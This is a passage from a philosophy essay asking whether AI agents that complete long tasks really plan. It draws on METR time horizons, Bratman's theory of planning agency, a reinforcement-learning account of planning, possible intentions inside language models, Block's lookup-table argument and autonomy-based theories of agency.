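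Time horizons can still support rough comparisons of planning. Dung expects higher degrees of planning to go with general intelligence, and it would be surprising if Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours, planned no further ahead than GPT-4, whose horizon is 3.6 minutes. But these figures don't show that Opus plans 200 times as far ahead, and a small difference between two current models may not reflect their planning at all.

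Time horizons fit another definition better. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven dimensions of agency, including the capacity "to formulate and carry out sequences of actions across time" in efficient pursuit of goals. Because this capacity includes carrying out the actions, an agent can improve it by making fewer slips, even if its plans stay the same.

### Planning built into the scaffold

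Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, count some AI systems as planners because of how they are built. Their "language agents" consist of a language model inside a program that keeps written files of the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans. The program passes goals and relevant memories to the model, prompts it for a plan, and uses the plan to guide the agent's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the files have the same functional roles as beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary psychology. They say the whole system is a full planning agent, even though a language model can't form memories or execute long-term plans by itself.

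Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what happens to the character, and a language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a detailed plan for the day. It can revise the plan when something unexpected happens. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met all the other residents, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its preparations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these conversations would be very hard to explain without the goal of holding a party.

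On this view, an agent doesn't need a long time horizon to plan. The characters ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. If they were already planning agents in 2023, later growth in time horizons can't mark when AI systems began to plan.

A long time horizon may not be sufficient for this kind of planning either. METR's basic scaffold has no separate plan file. An agent can write a plan in its reasoning and reread it later, but the program doesn't use that plan to direct the agent, so the model has to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument would probably extend to such an agent if the written plan reliably guided what it did next.

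Whether a plan guides an agent is an empirical question, and the party is weak evidence that it does. The character's behavior fits its goal, but a character with no plan might have arranged the same party by asking itself in each conversation what would help. An agent may not follow a file that is called its plan, as Oota and colleagues found when they compared agents' plans with their actions. Researchers could test whether a character's plan guides it by deleting the plan overnight and leaving its goals and memories in place. If the preparations went on unchanged, the plan had probably not been guiding them.

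### Bratman's planning agency

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats a plan as a commitment that shapes later thinking. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Copenhagen on Friday normally stops asking whether to go, starts asking how to get to the airport, and turns down a dinner at home on Friday. They don't need to have chosen a hotel yet. According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), such partial plans settle questions about the future, raise problems about how to carry them out, and filter the possible solutions. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes this as storing the results of deliberation, so that a decision made now can affect what the agent does later.

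Three norms apply to plans of this kind. An agent's plans should be consistent with each other and with what it believes. They should be means-end coherent, meaning that an agent that intends an end settles on the necessary means in time. And they should be stable, meaning that the agent doesn't keep reopening a decision without good reason.

A larger version of the shop repair illustrates these features. The shop also has a mobile app and an old wholesale site, which both send payment requests. An engineer new to the code would need two days to fix the double payments. An agent decides to use payment numbers, changes the whole system and passes every test.

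| Feature of the plan | Example in the repair | What passing the tests indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises questions about means | Having chosen payment numbers, the agent has to work out where to store them | Shows that the agent put the necessary means in place |
| Rules out conflicting options | The order machine must not create a new number when it repeats a request, or the payment machine will accept the repeat | Shows that the finished parts fit together; only suggests that the agent ruled out the conflicting option in advance |
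| Is partial | The agent chooses payment numbers before it knows how the wholesale site sends requests | Suggests this, because the agent had to work out details along the way |
| Has layers | The agent changes how it stores the numbers but keeps its decision to use them | Suggests this if the repair needed such a change |
| Settles what to do | The agent stops comparing payment numbers with daily refunds | Suggests this, because constant switching would probably leave the repair unfinished |
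| Resists reconsideration | The agent finds another repair that is about as good, and keeps to the first | Tests this only if such an alternative comes up |
| Outlasts the task | The agent exempts the wholesale site for now and intends to end the exemption next month | Never tests this |
| Holds against other tasks | Someone asks the agent to speed up the checkout, and the quickest way is to remove the payment check | Never tests this |

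Success is the strongest evidence that an agent took the necessary means, because the tests can't pass without them. But an agent can do what a norm requires without being guided by the norm. It might change the database first because it worked out that the payment machine would need the numbers, because published repairs usually start there, or because another order had failed. A transcript can help distinguish these cases. If the agent notes early on that it still has to decide where to store the numbers, and returns to the question before it needs the answer, the plan has probably posed a problem for it in Bratman's sense.

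Evidence that a plan has ruled out an option is harder to find. An agent might let the order machine create a new number for every repeat, see a test fail and correct the mistake. An agent whose plan worked as a filter would not have seriously considered that option, but its finished code could be identical.

Incompatible actions don't always show that an agent has inconsistent plans, either. In the 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player can reasonably aim at both to improve the chance of hitting one, but can't consistently intend to hit both. Similarly, an agent might build two incompatible fixes in separate copies of the code to find out which works better. Its plans would be inconsistent only if it planned to install both.

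The layers affect how we should judge an agent that departs from its plan. Bratman notes that a lower-level plan can break down while the higher-level plan stays intact. An agent that changes the lower level after a sensible reassessment will normally still count as governing itself over time. Oota and colleagues' measure of whether agents kept to their plans does not account for this difference.

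Passing the tests is weak evidence of stability. Suppose an agent compares every possible repair again at each of 200 steps and always chooses payment numbers. It never changes course, but it never commits to a repair either. Researchers could distinguish it from a committed agent by revealing, halfway through, another repair that would save ten minutes. The agent that keeps comparing should switch, while a committed agent should normally carry on. A committed agent should still reconsider if it learns that the payment company already rejects repeat payments, since Bratman defends only a modest conservatism about plans.

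The tests of goal drift with a simulated investment fund come close to this, because stakeholders pressed the agents to change course. But the tests mostly examined whether agents would keep a goal from their instructions, while Bratman's norm also covers plans that an agent has chosen for itself.

METR's method cannot test commitments that outlast a task, because every run starts afresh and ends when the agent submits its work. To end the wholesale site's exemption next month, an agent would have to remember the decision or arrange a reminder, and then treat the matter as settled. It might instead leave a note in the code that another model later acts on, which would make it unclear whose plan it was. Bratman's theory is about agents whose plans organize their lives over time, and for an AI system the lasting agent could be the model, a single run, or a project with its own memory files.

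METR also gives an agent only one task at a time, so the agent never has to protect the payment check from a later request to speed up the checkout. Simulated businesses such as MerchantBench come somewhat closer to testing this, since agents have to keep track of many orders and earlier decisions, but those orders and decisions all serve the same overall goal.

Philosophers also dispute why plans should meet these norms. Niko Kolodny suggests that the demand for coherence amounts to a concern for "psychic tidiness". Bratman replies that planning helps people with limited resources organize their lives, and that the norms track conditions of self-governance, both at a given time and over time. The practical part of this reply seems to apply to AI agents too, since they also have limited time and memory. The part about self-governance may not, because an agent can carry out an assigned task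 well without governing itself in Bratman's sense. Even if such an agent's plans had every feature in the table, it could still be unclear why the agent should follow the norms.

### A challenge from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, challenges Bratman's account of how intention and planning are related. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that an intention moves the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract rejects both claims and defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment".

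Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which an early choice affects which options are available later. Suppose the left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, while the right door has the opposite odds. A machine in the red room pays out on 20% of attempts, and one in the blue room on 80%. The left door then gives a 38% chance of a payout (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the right door gives 62%.

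Now suppose the player learns that the red machine will always pay. The chance of a payout rises to 94% through the left door and 86% through the right, so a player who simulates the outcomes should switch to the left door immediately. A player who only remembers which door paid more often would need many more attempts to discover that the left door is now better.

In such a simulation, an agent evaluates means and ends together, because the expected value of a choice depends on its possible outcomes and how likely they are. Deliberation is then a form of planning, so the agent can't form an intention before it plans. The shop example gives this view some support, because thinking about the means led the agent to replace one subgoal, preventing repeat requests, with another.

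But a defender of Bratman can answer that the main goal of preventing double payments stayed fixed throughout. Settling some decisions before thinking about others also leaves fewer sequences to compare. With four options at each of ten stages, an agent would have to simulate 1,048,576 sequences (4^10) to compare them all. Once it has settled the first three stages, only 16,384 are left (4^7). Bratman has this kind of saving in mind when he relates plans to limited resources, and an agent that plans by simulation could benefit from it too.

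The critique therefore seems stronger against the idea that agents always form intentions before they plan than against the idea that they have lasting plans. The experiments also show that people can plan by simulating outcomes, but not that all planning works this way.

If the critique is right, different AI systems count as planners. FLARE, the planner for knowledge graphs, simulates many routes, follows one link and then plans again. This is clearly planning by the reinforcement-learning definition, but it lacks an important part of planning agency on Bratman's account, because FLARE doesn't commit itself to the rest of the route. An agent that made a plan on the first day and followed it on the second without simulating anything would fit Bratman's account better.

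Either kind of agent could have a long time horizon. To apply the reinforcement-learning definition, researchers would need to know whether an agent has an accurate model of its environment and whether its choices change when it learns that an action now has a different result. Tests with unfamiliar rules or unwanted outcomes would then matter more than tests of whether an agent sticks to its decisions.

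### Intentions inside the model

Bratman's theory also raises the question of whether anything inside a language model plays the role of an intention. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, considers this in a paper that he discusses in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. Williams looks for five properties:

- Directive function: an intention drives a system to make something true, while a belief is meant to match what is already true.
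- Distality: an intention can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- Abstraction: it can leave details open.
- Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it prompts the search for means and restricts which other intentions the system can form.

According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

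One candidate is a function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a task. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it continues with "down". Researchers can extract the pattern that represents giving the opposite, and when they insert it while the model reads only "common", the model answers "rare". The other candidate is the representation of a planned rhyme, such as "rabbit", that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

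Both have something like a directive function, because activating them makes the model do the corresponding thing. But some philosophers hold that a thing's function depends on its history. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts evolved to pump it. A model trained only to predict existing text produces no text of its own during training, so its representations may not have acquired the function of directing action. This objection seems weaker for agents trained on the results of their own actions, since that training strengthens whatever led to success.

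The evidence for planning is also fairly strong, especially for the rhyme, because the representation of "rabbit" influenced the words leading up to it. The evidence for commitment is the weakest. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams explains that representations of "rabbit", "habit" and other possible endings are active at the same time and influence the output. The model then draws each word from a set of probabilities, so it might end the line with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another word in the rest. This is more like aiming at several targets in Bratman's video games than intending to hit one.

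An agent working on a long task can also settle a question by writing down its decision. Payment numbers and daily refunds may both be active possibilities until the agent writes "use payment numbers", a line it can read at every later step. The commitment might then consist of the written decision and the model's tendency to follow it.

Success on long tasks gives some evidence of such a tendency. If an agent had a 1% chance at each step of abandoning its chosen repair for no reason, it would keep to that repair for 200 steps only 13% of the time. Agents that regularly complete tasks this long must either abandon their decisions less often or recover easily when they do. But an agent may keep to its choice largely because of the code it has already changed. Once half the shop uses payment numbers, finishing the job is the easiest option even for an agent with no commitment to it. To test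 this, researchers could rerun the agent many times from just after its decision, before it has changed any code, and measure how often it keeps to its choice.

Looking inside a model is unlikely to answer the question on its own. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to match internal states to beliefs or intentions are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

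Others doubt that language models have the relevant intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have these. Even if they are right about the intentions behind an agent's words, a written plan could still control what the agent does next, much as a program controls a machine.

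Some accounts of agency also require a system to reflect on its intentions. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of agency in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject these attitudes, and a rational agent can assess whether they are justified and adopt principles for its conduct. Long and colleagues associate planning, memory and learning with the first level. They think such abilities make agency more likely, but don't claim that they are necessary or sufficient.

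A long time horizon gives little evidence about the two higher levels. An agent can drop daily refunds because a test failed, without considering why it had preferred them. If it wrote that it had chosen daily refunds only because it assumed the payment company couldn't reject repeats, and then changed its plan when it found this was false, that would suggest it was assessing its own reasons. But its written explanation might not describe what caused the change.

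### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block gave a general reason not to infer planning from success alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers storing a sensible reply for every possible course of an hour-long conversation. The resulting machine sounds intelligent, but it only looks up each reply. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

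A similar table could list the right command for every series of outputs that the shop's computers might return. A program that looked up each command in the table would complete the repair and pass every test, but all the planning would have happened when someone filled in the table.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. If each command had only ten possible results, a run of 100 commands could go in 10^100 ways, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion parameters stores everything it has learned in only 10^12 numbers, so it can't have a separate entry for each situation and has to apply what it learned from some situations to others.

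Varied new tasks make the table even less plausible as an explanation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent that had to navigate a grid to a goal. Its performance held up when they changed the grid without changing its difficulty. A table of remembered grids would have failed on any grid that wasn't in it.

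This reply doesn't refute Block's conceptual point, because even a table that nobody can build is an example of how the same behavior could occur without planning. The reply also doesn't rule out learned routines. A few thousand flexible routines would fit easily inside a model, and together they could handle many situations that never appeared in training. Ruling out the table is therefore only a small step towards showing that agents plan.

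Most of the theories above would exclude the table anyway. Dung requires learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and the programmers supplied everything in the table. The table also contains no plan that could settle a question in Bratman's sense, since it only matches the history so far to the next command. Block's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a time horizon as a direct measure of planning, because the programmers could give the table any time horizon they wanted.

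### Agents that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a requirement that longer tasks can't meet. They start from theories that explain the mind through a living body's interaction with its surroundings, and argue that an autonomous agent must satisfy three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
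- Normativity: its own need to survive determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself is the source of its dealings with the environment.

Their example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane and the chemical network that make it a separate individual. The bacterium needs sugar to keep this going, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It changes its own movement to find more sugar. By contrast, a patient whom a nurse moves into a better position benefits from the movement but isn't acting.

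Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the individuality condition because people build and maintain them, and the normativity condition because their goals come from outside and nothing is at stake for them. When an agent fails to repair the online shop, for example, the shop loses money but the model is unchanged.

Part of the evidence for this second failure is now out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros say ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, whereas current agents often notice and correct errors during a task. This doesn't refute their main claim, because the agent still judges its work by a standard someone else supplied.

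Long tasks bear mainly on the third condition. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools make a language model less purely reactive, so it partly meets this condition. An agent that works for hours after a single instruction, choosing which logs to read and which changes to make, comes closer to meeting it than a chatbot that waits for each new message.

Suppose an agent had to pay for its own computing from business profits and would shut down permanently if it ran out of money. Some outcomes would then threaten its existence, as poison threatens the bacterium. If it also trained on its own experience, its activity would help shape what it became. Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that engineers had built the agent and chosen its goal. Even so, these changes would bring it closer to their conditions for agency than any increase in its time horizon would,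 even if it planned no better.

One objection is that these conditions have little to do with planning. A bacterium meets them without planning anything, and a system that can plan a two-day repair could still fail them. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models can comfortably count as agents on the rival view that the mind consists of processing representations. They could therefore agree with Dung about how well a system plans and still disagree about whether it is an autonomous agent.

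They distinguish an operation, which is a series of events that an observer can interpret as means to an end, from an action, which gets its purpose from the agent that performs it. They use the word "task" for something that a machine can carry out as an operation and a person as an action. In these terms, METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, which does not show whether the system has performed an action.
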